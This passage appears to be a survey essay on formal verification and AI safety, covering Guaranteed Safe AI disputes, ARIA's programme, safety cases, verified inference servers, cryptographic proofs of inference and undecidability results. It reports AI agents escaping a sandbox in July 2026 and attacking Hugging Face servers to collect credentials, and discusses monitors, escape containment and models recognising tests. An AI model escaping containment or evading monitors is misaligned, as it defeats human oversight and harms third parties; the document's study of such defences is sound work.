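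Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that strong guarantees about the physical world are possible in the near future. His main example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the lander's software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

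Ammann replies that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows for everything the real system can do and perhaps more. This also answers Dickson's objection that nobody can collect enough data about the initial state of the world. Dickson points out that a map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. The greenhouse proof needs only the fact that the temperature starts at or below 30, not the position of every air molecule.

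The reply answers the demand for exact simulation, but someone still has to show that the bound is sound. Ammann's example of a useful simplification comes from Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulator that represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, but she acknowledges that the simplification has no certified limit on its error. The example shows that a rough model can be good enough for a game, but a guarantee requires much more.

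In a comment under Ammann's post, someone who appears to be Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, dismisses the idea that people can find sound approximations that are also tight enough to be useful. The commenter also argues that runtime monitoring would be pointless for anyone who really believed in the guarantee. This second objection is mistaken because the guarantee is conditional. The greenhouse owner can be certain that the limit holds if d is at most 1, so the owner has to monitor d to know whether the guarantee applies.

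### The dispute about DNA

The fiercest disagreement is about machines that synthesise DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that these machines should not operate without a proof of safety, and that design software should produce only what is provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus will affect people requires simulating the whole body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

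Defenders have given two different answers. In a comment under Ammann's post, Omohundro says that he and Tegmark meant a machine whose gatekeeper lets it produce only sequences on a biosafety board's list, not a machine that works out which DNA is harmless. The 2023 paper does not make this clear, so its critics read it fairly, but their objection does not refute the narrower proposal. The specification is that every sequence the machine makes is on the list, and a program can check this without modelling any biology. The board makes the biological judgements, and a researcher who wants a new sequence has to wait for the board to approve it.

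Ammann's own answer is more ambitious. She argues that one can show that a virus cannot infect people by checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. This does not require simulating a body. Requiring such a check would also block some useful gene therapies, so it errs on the side of caution. She presents it as an illustration and says that it is too hard for current methods.

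Even if someone could carry out those checks, the rule would cover only one route to harm, and an overapproximation protects people only from the harms that the specification includes. A virus that destroys wheat would pass because it cannot enter a human cell, yet it could cause a famine. Dickson mentions another route, where someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert harmful DNA directly into human cells.

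### Which objections leave the narrow uses standing

Hatfield-Dodds objects that model weights are intractable to reason about. His objection applies to proofs about large networks, but not to a gatekeeper. Ammann largely agrees with him about the weights, but points out that Guaranteed Safe AI involves no claims about a large model's internals.

He also objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and why. But moving a problem can make it easier. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, where the rules are much simpler than any program that plays well. In the greenhouse, one line describes the world, while the AI system may have billions of parameters. This argument fails where the AI system's surroundings are more complicated than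 the system itself, as a society that responds to its advice almost certainly is.

Dickson complains that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe objects that the approach does not rely on a zero failure rate, since a specification can set a maximum probability of harm. This is true of the position paper but not of Tegmark and Omohundro, who write of making sure that an AGI never lies, never escapes and never invents a bioweapon.

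Dickson also expected that AI would not help much with modelling and specification until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. AI-written proofs have since become far easier to produce, but he had already conceded that AI would help with proving. The large proofs of 2026 concern software, whose behaviour engineers can describe exactly, so they offer little evidence that AI can produce sound models of cells or crowds.

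His fifth objection applies even to the narrowest uses. Someone who buys a DNA synthesiser that comes with a proof still needs to know that the proof describes that particular machine, and that the machine has no hidden defects or back doors. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. These can replace some physical inspection, but someone still has to examine the hardware or trust its manufacturer.

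The hardest question for the general version is how to deal with AI systems that no gatekeeper checks. Hatfield-Dodds argues that explicit software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so some developers will keep using systems without proofs. He adds that anyone can turn an AI tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Omohundro replies that a powerful AI that accepts only formal problems, and returns solutions with proofs, could solve any problem people want solved. That is too optimistic, because most of what people want has no formal statement. A gatekeeper at one power station also cannot stop an AI system from acting through a computer that has no gatekeeper, so Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal needs global standards for chips.

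Ammann accepts much of this. She considers the approach suitable for power grids, supply chains and other scientifically well-understood systems. She thinks it unsuitable for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and for chatbots, because language is too open for a formal definition of safety. She also limits it to AI systems that are dangerous to deal with directly but cannot discover new physical principles by thought and calculation alone. She argues that the approach is important because many narrow applications could together protect the infrastructure a hostile AI system would attack. The comment apparently by Hatfield-Dodds criticizes advocates for describing closed, well-understood settings when they discuss feasibility, but dangerous AI in general when they argue for importance. Ammann's reply states the limits more openly than the earlier papers did, but it does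 not remove this mismatch.

### ARIA's programme

The same comment calls the agenda "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, was meant to provide one. The programme's first thesis appeared in early 2024, when Dalrymple was its director. It aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas where mistakes are dangerous. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. The programme had three areas: tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning, and applications.

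In May 2026 Ammann, the programme's new director, published a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which explains two changes. First, AI had advanced faster than expected in the first thesis, so ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area and moved the £18 million set aside for fine-tuning models to the tools. This makes sense if general-purpose models can write proofs without special training, as they increasingly can. Second, ARIA had come to see timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, for example through secure software and reliable infrastructure.

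One planned tool is a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. Another is a database that many AI agents can use at once and that can require a proof before it accepts a new statement. Other teams are working on how people can review specifications, and on how those affected by a system can help decide which risks are acceptable. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions, so people will need to examine these most carefully.

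By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the programme's money for tools but not all of it for applications. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its applications start with cybersecurity. The revised thesis sets out plans but does not present a gatekeeper that controls a real power grid or factory. For evidence that verified software can withstand attack, it relies on earlier work such as HACMS, an American military research programme. In HACMS, components including the seL4 microkernel held up when experts tried to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter. One of ARIA's own projects deals with the servers that run AI models.

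ARIA has thus moved towards the part of the agenda that critics doubt least. Another sceptical comment under Ammann's post says that better software security would be great but is "not really an AI safety agenda". That seems too dismissive, since the agents in the July 2026 breakout escaped through software vulnerabilities. But secure software would not show whether a plan that an AI system openly proposes is harmful, which the gatekeeper was supposed to determine.

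### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by several kinds of evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Britain began requiring one for every offshore oil platform after the explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models.

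For the greenhouse, the main claim would be that the plants will not overheat this summer. The proof would support one part of the argument, that the rule works if d is at most 1. Weather records would support the bound on d, and maintenance reports the claim that the cooler works. For a training run, the main claim might be that no agent will reach outside computers. Developers could support it with a proof about the program that filters network traffic, tests of how often monitors detect an attempted escape, and drills of how quickly staff can stop the run.

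A safety case is a weaker standard than a proof because it allows evidence that leaves room for error. If its argument needs three claims and each has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 15 per cent. Engineers can reduce the risk by adding safeguards, but these may fail together. Fog, for example, can blind both a camera and a laser scanner.

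Test evidence also supports less than it may seem to. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But, as with the cash machine's withdrawals, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about three in a million miles, and only while conditions stay the same. Conditions may change, for example, if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to the cars.

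Dalrymple and colleagues call for a safety case with quantitative guarantees, which can include both tests and theory. They cite bridges as an example of theory improving safety. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better understanding of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. A safety case can complement Guaranteed Safe AI by supplying evidence that a proof's world model is right.

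But no program can check a whole safety case the way a proof assistant checks a proof. People have to judge it, and they may want to approve the system. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire, partly because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

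A training run poses a further problem because the system changes during it. A safety case for the next month of training has to cover a model that does not exist yet, using evidence from earlier versions that may have been less able to escape or to recognise a test. Developers can stop at intervals to update the evidence, much as a gatekeeper can approve a plan for a limited time. The safe length of these intervals depends on how quickly dangerous abilities can appear, and no proof in this field bounds that speed.

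## Proofs about the hardware and software that run a model

A proof about the program that filters an agent's network traffic remains valid when developers retrain the agent, because it doesn't involve the agent's weights. Some researchers want to use proofs mainly for the software and hardware around a model, and leave the model itself unproved. They would verify the compilers that turn the model's operations into machine code, the server software that passes it requests, the isolation software that confines it, and the chips it runs on.

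In 2026 Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving surveyed experts on whether formal methods "could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs", according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). Earlier surveys explain why this has rarely been done. In 2020 Hubert Garavel and colleagues questioned 130 experts, and the main obstacles they identified included a lack of trained people, tools that are hard to use, and poor performance. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) found similar obstacles in a survey of industry and academia. Language models can make up for some of the missing training. But Donaldson expects them to lead to many more people who know enough to be effective and fewer with deep expertise, which judging a specification may well require.

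### Refinement

One program refines another if, for every input, the first can produce only results that the second allows. The second program is the specification, and it can be slow and simple so that people can read it and agree that it is right. A proof of refinement then extends that judgement to a fast program that is too complicated to check by reading. The proofs about seL4 and CompCert both show refinement.

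Suppose each token t has a number v(t), and a program must report the average of these numbers after every token of a text. The reference program starts again each time and adds up all the numbers so far, so for 1,000 tokens it looks up 500,500 numbers. The optimised program keeps a running total T and looks up only 1,000. The proof uses an invariant that links the two:

T = v(t₁) + … + v(tₙ).

Both sides of the invariant are 0 before the first token, and each new token adds the same number to both. As long as the invariant holds, T/n is the average that the reference program reports.

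Language-model servers also store intermediate results for earlier tokens, and they sometimes share them between customers. If two texts begin with the same 500 tokens, the server can process that opening once and reuse the results, which engineers call prefix caching. Suppose the averaging program finds a stored total by comparing only the first ten tokens. If two customers' texts match for ten tokens and then differ, the second customer gets a total based on the first customer's words. Tests miss this fault unless they include two such texts, but the proof fails at the step that retrieves the total. In 2025 the developers of vLLM, a popular open-source server for language models, fixed a related flaw that let an attacker construct different texts that the cache would treat as identical.

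Keystone, a project at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, aims to prove refinement for high-performance inference software, which runs a trained model to produce answers. ARIA funds the project through its Safeguarded AI programme. Donaldson, one of the researchers, points out that inference has an unusually clean specification for such a large system, because a transformer computes a well-defined function of its weights and the preceding tokens. The proof would have to cover optimisations such as prefix caching and continuous batching, which lets new requests join a group that the chip is already processing.

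Such a theorem would show that every reply comes from the stated function and that no other customer's text can change it. The theorem has to cover the probabilities of tokens as well as the tokens themselves, because a transformer returns a probability for each possible next token and the server usually picks one at random. If the reference program permits every token with a probability above zero, a server that always picks the least likely token still refines it.

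Rounding causes more trouble. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same question 1,000 times with random choice switched off, and got 80 different replies. The number of requests in a batch affected the order in which the chip added numbers, and therefore how it rounded the results, so other customers' traffic could change a reply. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 replies were identical, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. A refinement proof needs either this slower arithmetic or a specification that tolerates small differences, but a small difference can change one token and then the rest of the reply.

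The mathematical function also has no running time, so the theorem does not limit what customers can learn from delays. A server with prefix caching answers faster if someone has recently sent a prompt with the same opening, which lets an attacker test guesses about other people's prompts. Chenchen Gu and colleagues found in 2025 that seven providers shared caches between customers. Preventing this leak requires a separate specification. Availability requires one too, because a server that never answers can still satisfy a theorem about the correctness of its answers. Verifying the server does not change the model's answers, so a model that gives dangerous medical advice will still give it.

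Keystone has just begun. In *High Voltage*, the verification company Galois describes a smaller trial that it is running with Math, Inc. and with funding from RAND, an American research organisation. The trial covers about 1,200 of Linux's tens of millions of lines, the code that sets up an encrypted WireGuard connection between two computers. Galois and Math, Inc. will attempt an AI-assisted proof that this code follows the WireGuard protocol and has no memory-safety errors.

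### Graphics processors and their compilers

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which execute a program in thousands of threads at once. This makes data races a common fault. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory location in no fixed order and at least one of them writes to it. GPUVerify, a tool that Donaldson and his colleagues began in 2011, proves that a program has no data races by examining two arbitrary threads. Since every race involves two threads, a proof for an arbitrary pair covers them all. To account for the other threads, GPUVerify assumes that they may leave any values in shared memory, which causes false alarms in programs that are safe only because of what those threads have written.

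If a proof covers only an inference server's source code, a compiler bug can still make the server behave incorrectly. When Donaldson presented GPUVerify, people often asked whether they could trust the GPU's compiler. His group later tested graphics compilers by rewriting programs in ways that should not change the picture and comparing the results. They found bugs in every combination of GPU and driver they tried. One bug let a malicious web page on a Samsung phone capture the contents of other browser tabs. These tests took place almost a decade ago and covered compilers for graphics, not AI.

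Chip makers have long used formal verification. In 2009 Roope Kaivola and colleagues reported that Intel had used it in place of most testing for the part of its Core i7 processor that executes instructions. Proving that instructions give the right results did not protect that generation of processors from Meltdown, because Meltdown extracts data through timing. Verification tools can also be wrong. Donaldson's group found errors in major commercial programs that check whether a circuit design matches its specification, including errors that made a program confirm a false match.

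A proof about a chip's design also doesn't cover manufacturing defects or wear. In 2021, Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported that a few processor cores per several thousand machines sometimes miscalculated, often without warning.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Customers usually have no access to the server. Someone who pays for a large model may receive answers from a cheaper one, and a regulator cannot tell whether a company serves the public the model it submitted for testing. A cryptographic proof of inference addresses this by checking one computation after it has happened. The provider first publishes a commitment c, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For an input x and an output y, it then proves that

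*there are weights w with commitment c for which the model, run on x, gives y.*

Unlike a refinement theorem, this check covers only one input. But it does not rely on the provider's server, compiler or chips working correctly, because a wrongly computed reply would fail it.

Checking a computation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers, and in 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check such a product. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). A prover claims that their product C has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8).

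1. The verifier picks a random pair of numbers, say r = (1, 5).
2. She multiplies B by r to get (2, 11), then A by the result to get (24, 50).
3. She multiplies C by r. This also gives (24, 50), so she accepts.

If the prover had claimed 9 instead of 8, the last step would have given (24, 55). When the verifier picks each number at random from a million possibilities, a false product passes with probability at most one in a million. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the check takes 75 million multiplications, compared with 125 billion to compute the product the usual way. Practical systems add cryptography so that the customer doesn't need the weights.

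Producing the proof takes a lot of computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, put the usual overhead at a factor of 1,000 or more. They cite zkLLM, which takes around 15 minutes to prove an inference by a model with up to 13 billion parameters. Polyhedra (2025), which sells such technology, reported about 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single processor core. At that rate, 1,024 tokens would take almost 43 hours.

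By November 2026, these proofs required much less computation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. On a single data-centre GPU, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second, or one 1,024-token request every 9 seconds. The proof for such a request is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor.

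Proving a reply still takes about 72 times as much GPU time as generating it, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A provider that uses 1,000 GPUs for inference would need roughly 72,000 more to prove every reply. Proving one reply in 1,000 would increase the number of GPUs needed by only about 7 per cent. If auditors pick 300 replies at random after the provider has sent them, a provider that cheats on 1 per cent of replies has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every check.

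Anchuri and colleagues reduce the provider's work further, from minutes to milliseconds, by giving up full proof. The provider commits to the value of every unit in the network during the computation. The customer then picks an output at random and traces a random path back to the input, checking one unit in each layer against the weights. Checking isolated units would work less well, because two different models often produce values that diverge only in the late layers. In experiments, the method reliably detected the use of a substantially different model, and several attempts to forge the values failed. But the researchers only conjecture that forgery is hard in general, and the method reveals some information about the model. They also offer a protocol for two competing servers, which works if at least one is honest. The servers repeatedly halve the part of the computation on which they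 disagree, so settling a dispute over a billion steps takes about 30 rounds.

People still have to check parts of FlashProve. It has a fast verifier and a slow one written in Lean, with a proof that the slow one accepts only what the soundness theorem covers. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol. Help Net Security notes that the program that produces the proofs is not formally verified. A bug in that program cannot make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it might leak the weights.

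The proved statement can also leave out something the customer cares about. If x does not include the hidden instructions that the provider adds to her question, the provider can change them freely. If the statement doesn't fix the random choices in advance, the provider can generate 100 replies and send the one that best serves its interests. Even if the statement covers both, the proof only identifies which model produced the answer, so an answer that cites an invented court case can still come with a valid proof.

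### Tested and proved isolation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of the isolated environment where they were working on hacking tasks. The company's usual safeguards were switched off, so safety depended on that environment. OpenAI had tested it, but nobody had proved that it would contain an agent whatever actions the agent took. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and collected login credentials.

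Kang and Kim describe isolation software as a monitor that blocks any step a policy forbids but does not establish whether the confined program is safe. A monitor can only stop steps that pass through it, so engineers must also show that the program cannot bypass it. They can check this directly if they can list every path out of the environment. Otherwise they need a general proof.

A proof would have ruled out the vulnerabilities that the agents exploited only if it covered the code of every component they could reach. Kang and Kim list four risks that would remain even then: an unsound verifier, an inconsistent logical theory, the specification gap and the modelling gap. As an example of the specification gap, the definition of escape might cover network connections but not a file that an employee copies to another computer.

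Many proofs can share the same verifier, theory and definitions, but each installation needs its own check that the formal model matches the deployed system, and an update or a defective chip can break that match. Attackers also have a strong reason to look for mismatches.

Building a simpler system makes a mismatch less likely. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes strictly separated zones, verified protocols between them, data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, and components with only the features they need. RAND considers the design feasible with existing technology but recommends it only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because it requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. An agent that needs to browse the web and install new programs could not work there. A model that only answers questions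 could, but the verified protocols would not prevent it from giving bad advice.

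## Theorems that say verification must fail

Fixing a data centre's software and limiting its connections removes much of what makes agents useful. Developers could avoid these restrictions if they had a verifier that could correctly determine whether any agent was safe. Mathematicians ruled out such a verifier long before AI agents existed, and since 2025 several papers have applied their results to AI.

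### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Suppose a specification forbids an agent to delete a company's backups. For any program M and input w, a programmer can build an agent that does the following:

1. It runs M on w in a simulation, so that nothing M does affects the outside world.
2. If M stops, it deletes the backups.

The agent violates the specification exactly when M stops on w. A verifier that always finished and was always right about such agents would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

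*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), a preprint (a paper posted before peer review), credits this construction to a 2021 article by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026), also a preprint, adapts it to agents that use tools. It describes an agent that calls a tool, waits for the result and then runs a dangerous program. The agent is harmless only if the tool never finishes, so predicting what the agent will do is as hard as predicting whether the tool will stop.

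The proof that no program can solve the halting problem is short. Suppose a program H could tell whether any given program stops. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H predicts that D stops, and stops if H predicts that D loops forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. Most later proofs of this kind use some variant of D.

Even a short, readable program can be hard to judge. Pérez-Acle describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. There is no known counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so no practical test will show the program misbehaving, but a sound verifier could approve it only with a proof of the conjecture.

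In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do:

*If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm correctly decides for every program whether it has the property.*

The proof works much like the one about the backups. Suppose a program that runs forever without producing any output lacks the property, and let Q be a program that has it. We can build a program that simulates M on w and, if M stops, behaves like Q. This program has the property exactly when M stops. If the silent program has the property instead, we choose a Q that lacks it. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop, which are easy to answer. But it does imply, as Franco and Gershenson point out, that no filter or guardrail can block every program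 that behaves like a given dangerous one and let all the others through.

If a program breaks a simple prohibition, anyone who runs it on the right input for long enough will see the violation. Pérez-Acle shows that for some other requirements, no method can confirm every violation either. Suppose a program must eventually answer every customer. A customer who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow, so waiting never proves a violation. Nor does answering a million customers prove that the next one will get an answer.

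### When time and memory are limited

Real computers have finite memory, and their operators can stop a program after a fixed time. Someone can check whether an agent deletes the backups within T steps on a given input by running a copy in a sandbox for T steps. The question is therefore decidable, but Pérez-Acle proves that no method that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. For any such verifier, a variant of D runs the verifier on the variant's own code with the limit T. It deletes the backups if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". If the verdict arrives with even a few steps to spare, the variant has time to make it wrong, so a verifier that is always right needs time roughly proportional to T for this program. The program can be short even when T is huge. The number 10¹⁸ has only 19 digits, but running that many steps at a billion per second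 takes more than 30 years.

Pérez-Acle also built such programs to defeat eight simple verifiers. Only the verifier that ran each program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven were always wrong, including one that ran programs for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden command. Random programs were much easier to judge. About 1.6 per cent of 2.2 million were unsafe, and a test of 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones that Pérez-Acle could identify. The hard cases therefore seem to be mostly programs designed to be hard, although we can learn little about the code that agents write from random programs of at most 24 instructions.

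Franco and Gershenson identify three limits that together make an agent's safety decidable, as long as a program can recognise each forbidden request. The limits cap how many entries the agent's context (its record of inputs and results) can hold, how large each entry can be, and how long each tool can run. Under these limits, the agent must eventually stop or return to an earlier context, after which it repeats itself. Removing any one limit makes safety undecidable again.

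Even with all three limits, a context with room for 1,000 entries, each with about 50,000 possible values, can take around 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ forms. A verifier that can only observe the agent's choices may have to check nearly all of them. Reading the agent's code can help, but in the worst case the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Because IP equals PSPACE, every true claim that such an agent is safe has an interactive proof that an efficient verifier can check, but producing that proof may take far more computation than is feasible.

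In another preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) examines guarantees that must cover all finite systems at once. He finds that safety is decidable but PSPACE-hard for one fixed finite system. For all finite systems together, he uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem to show that the problem is co-RE-complete. This means a search will eventually find a violation if one exists, but no method can confirm safety in every case where none exists, and no problem of this kind is harder.

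The agent that deletes the backups shows why it does not help to consider only finite machines. If M stops, its whole run fits on some finite machine, so the agent is safe on every finite machine exactly when M never stops. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a guarantee must cover all finite systems because an AI that rewrites itself could turn into any of them. But an operator who runs an agent on one known machine and allows no unapproved changes only needs a guarantee for that machine.

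### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, compare what a system can solve with what the people who trust it can prove. Their paper passed peer review for FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing. They consider a system that receives problems, such as programs to check, and either answers or returns "don't know". They define three properties:

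- *Accurate:* every answer the system gives is correct, though it may decline to answer.
- *Trusted* by a group of people: everyone in the group assumes that the system is accurate.
- *Human-level reasoning:* if a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has a chance above zero of solving it too.

Here accuracy stands in for safety, and human-level reasoning for general intelligence. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three properties:

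*If a system is accurate and some group trusts it, it is not a human-level reasoning system.*

They prove this for checking programs, for planning, and for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

For a simple version of the proof, let A be an accurate system that judges whether programs always stop. Suppose that A always finishes and makes no random choices. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own code, loops forever if A answers "G always stops", and stops otherwise. If A gave that answer, G would loop forever and A would be wrong, so an accurate A never gives it, and G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore prove that G stops, but A can only return "don't know".

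The full proof also covers systems that make random choices or may run forever. It uses a different G, whose input is a program P and a record of a possible run of A. G checks whether the record is valid and ends with A concluding that P always stops. If so, G runs P on the same input and returns a different result from P's. Otherwise G stops immediately. If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P always stops. But no possible run of A can conclude that G always stops, because G, given its own code and the record of that run, would have to return a result different from its own. So A has no chance of giving the right answer about G.

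Developers could train a new system A′ to give the right answer about G, but the same construction then produces a program that defeats A′. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a similar result for systems that may be wrong but are roughly calibrated, meaning that if the system answers "stops" with probability p, the program must stop with a probability within 0.25 of p.

The theorem depends heavily on its definitions, under which a system lacks human-level reasoning if it cannot solve even one problem that a person can provably solve. By that standard, a chess program that beats every grandmaster fails if an amateur can solve one position that it can't. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that a system could fail this standard and still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

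The definition of trust matters even more. The person's proof that G stops assumes that A is accurate, so it doesn't show that G stops if A is inaccurate. A can also prove that G stops if A is accurate, but it cannot give "G stops" as its answer, because G's behaviour depends on that answer. A second AI system that assumes A is accurate could solve the problem as easily as a person. A program that waited for a mathematician's answer and then did the opposite would put her in A's position. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that machines can never match human minds, but Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim this.

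The proof also shows a limit on AI systems that rely on formal proofs. Suppose A can search for proofs of any length and gives only answers that it can prove in a theory T whose theorems are all true. If T could prove that A is accurate, it could also prove that G always stops. A would eventually find this proof and answer that G always stops, which an accurate A can never do. So T cannot prove that A is accurate, and people who trust A need grounds from outside T.

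### What a fixed verifier misses

Pérez-Acle shows that a safe program only slightly longer than a given verifier can be one that the verifier cannot approve. Suppose a sound verifier approves a program only if it comes with a valid certificate of safety. Someone can write a program that searches for a certificate for itself and deletes the backups if it finds one. No valid certificate can exist, because the verifier would then approve an unsafe program. The search therefore never succeeds, so the program is safe but can never be approved. The program consists of the verifier and a fixed amount of extra code, which was less than 1,000 characters long in Pérez-Acle's demonstrations.

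Every sound verifier of this kind misses infinitely many safe programs, because a programmer could fix a finite number of omissions by adding a list of the missed programs. This does not show that any of them are useful, since a missed program might be one that endlessly searches for permission to delete backups.

Kang and Kim use similar reasoning in their preprint to prove that a better AI attacker cannot make safety decidable. Every exploit the attacker finds is real, so its search can be wrong only when it stops and reports none. If it were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could list them as exceptions, and the corrected search would decide the safety of every program, which is impossible. The search must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. A report of no exploits is reliable only where people know a computable limit on the number of candidates to try.

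The preprint with the most doubtful conclusion is Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. Let x be a record of one interaction with an AI system, and let P(x) mean that the system complied with its policy. Hasan proves that for any sound theory of the relevant kind, once n is large enough, no statement of this form has a proof:

P(x) and K(x) > n.

The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. For any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove K(x) > L for any x. Otherwise, as in Legg's 2006 proof about predictors, a short program could search for such a proof and print x, which would contradict the claim that x has no short program.

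Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a certain complexity. But the theorem only prevents a formal theory from proving that an interaction is complex, and a safety verifier doesn't have to prove that. Suppose a policy requires a car to stop at least five metres before an obstacle. The car's sensor log may contain a million random bits, but a simple program can still read the distance and confirm that the car complied. The conclusion therefore fails whenever a computer can check compliance directly. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each interaction, but a fixed verifier would have to check those proofs too.

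*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), also a preprint, argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every system. One argument relies on Rice's theorem and on the NP-hardness of verifying fixed networks. The other is statistical. A fast verifier can test only a limited number of inputs, and two systems may behave identically on all of those but differently on others.

The statistical argument works only against verifiers that do not look inside the system. In Agarwal's own example, a system returns 1 if its input is greater than a number θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a verifier that tests only other inputs cannot distinguish them, but one that reads θ can immediately. The NP-hardness argument does not have this weakness, and it proves the main claim on its own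 if, as most specialists believe, NP-hard problems have no fast general solution.

Agarwal also tried interval arithmetic on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The method proved the desired property for regions covering up to 49 per cent of the square of interest but failed on regions covering 64 per cent or more. The network was only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may have been false on the larger regions. The failures therefore don't necessarily show that a sound verifier missed a true property.

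### An agent that trusts its successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) describes another obstacle, which affects AI systems that build their own successors. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a theory T, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent cannot predict everything its successor will do, so it has to argue in general terms that the successor will act only if T proves the action safe, and that whatever T proves is true.

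For the second part, the agent would need T to prove the following for each statement φ about the safety of an action:

*If T proves φ, then φ is true.*

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove this conditional only for statements φ that it already proves. The result follows from Gödel's theorem that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves the conditional for some φ, and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The extended theory then proves that T doesn't prove φ. But if T doesn't prove φ, assuming that φ is false cannot cause a contradiction. The extended theory therefore proves its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. So assuming that φ is false leads to a contradiction, which means T proves φ.

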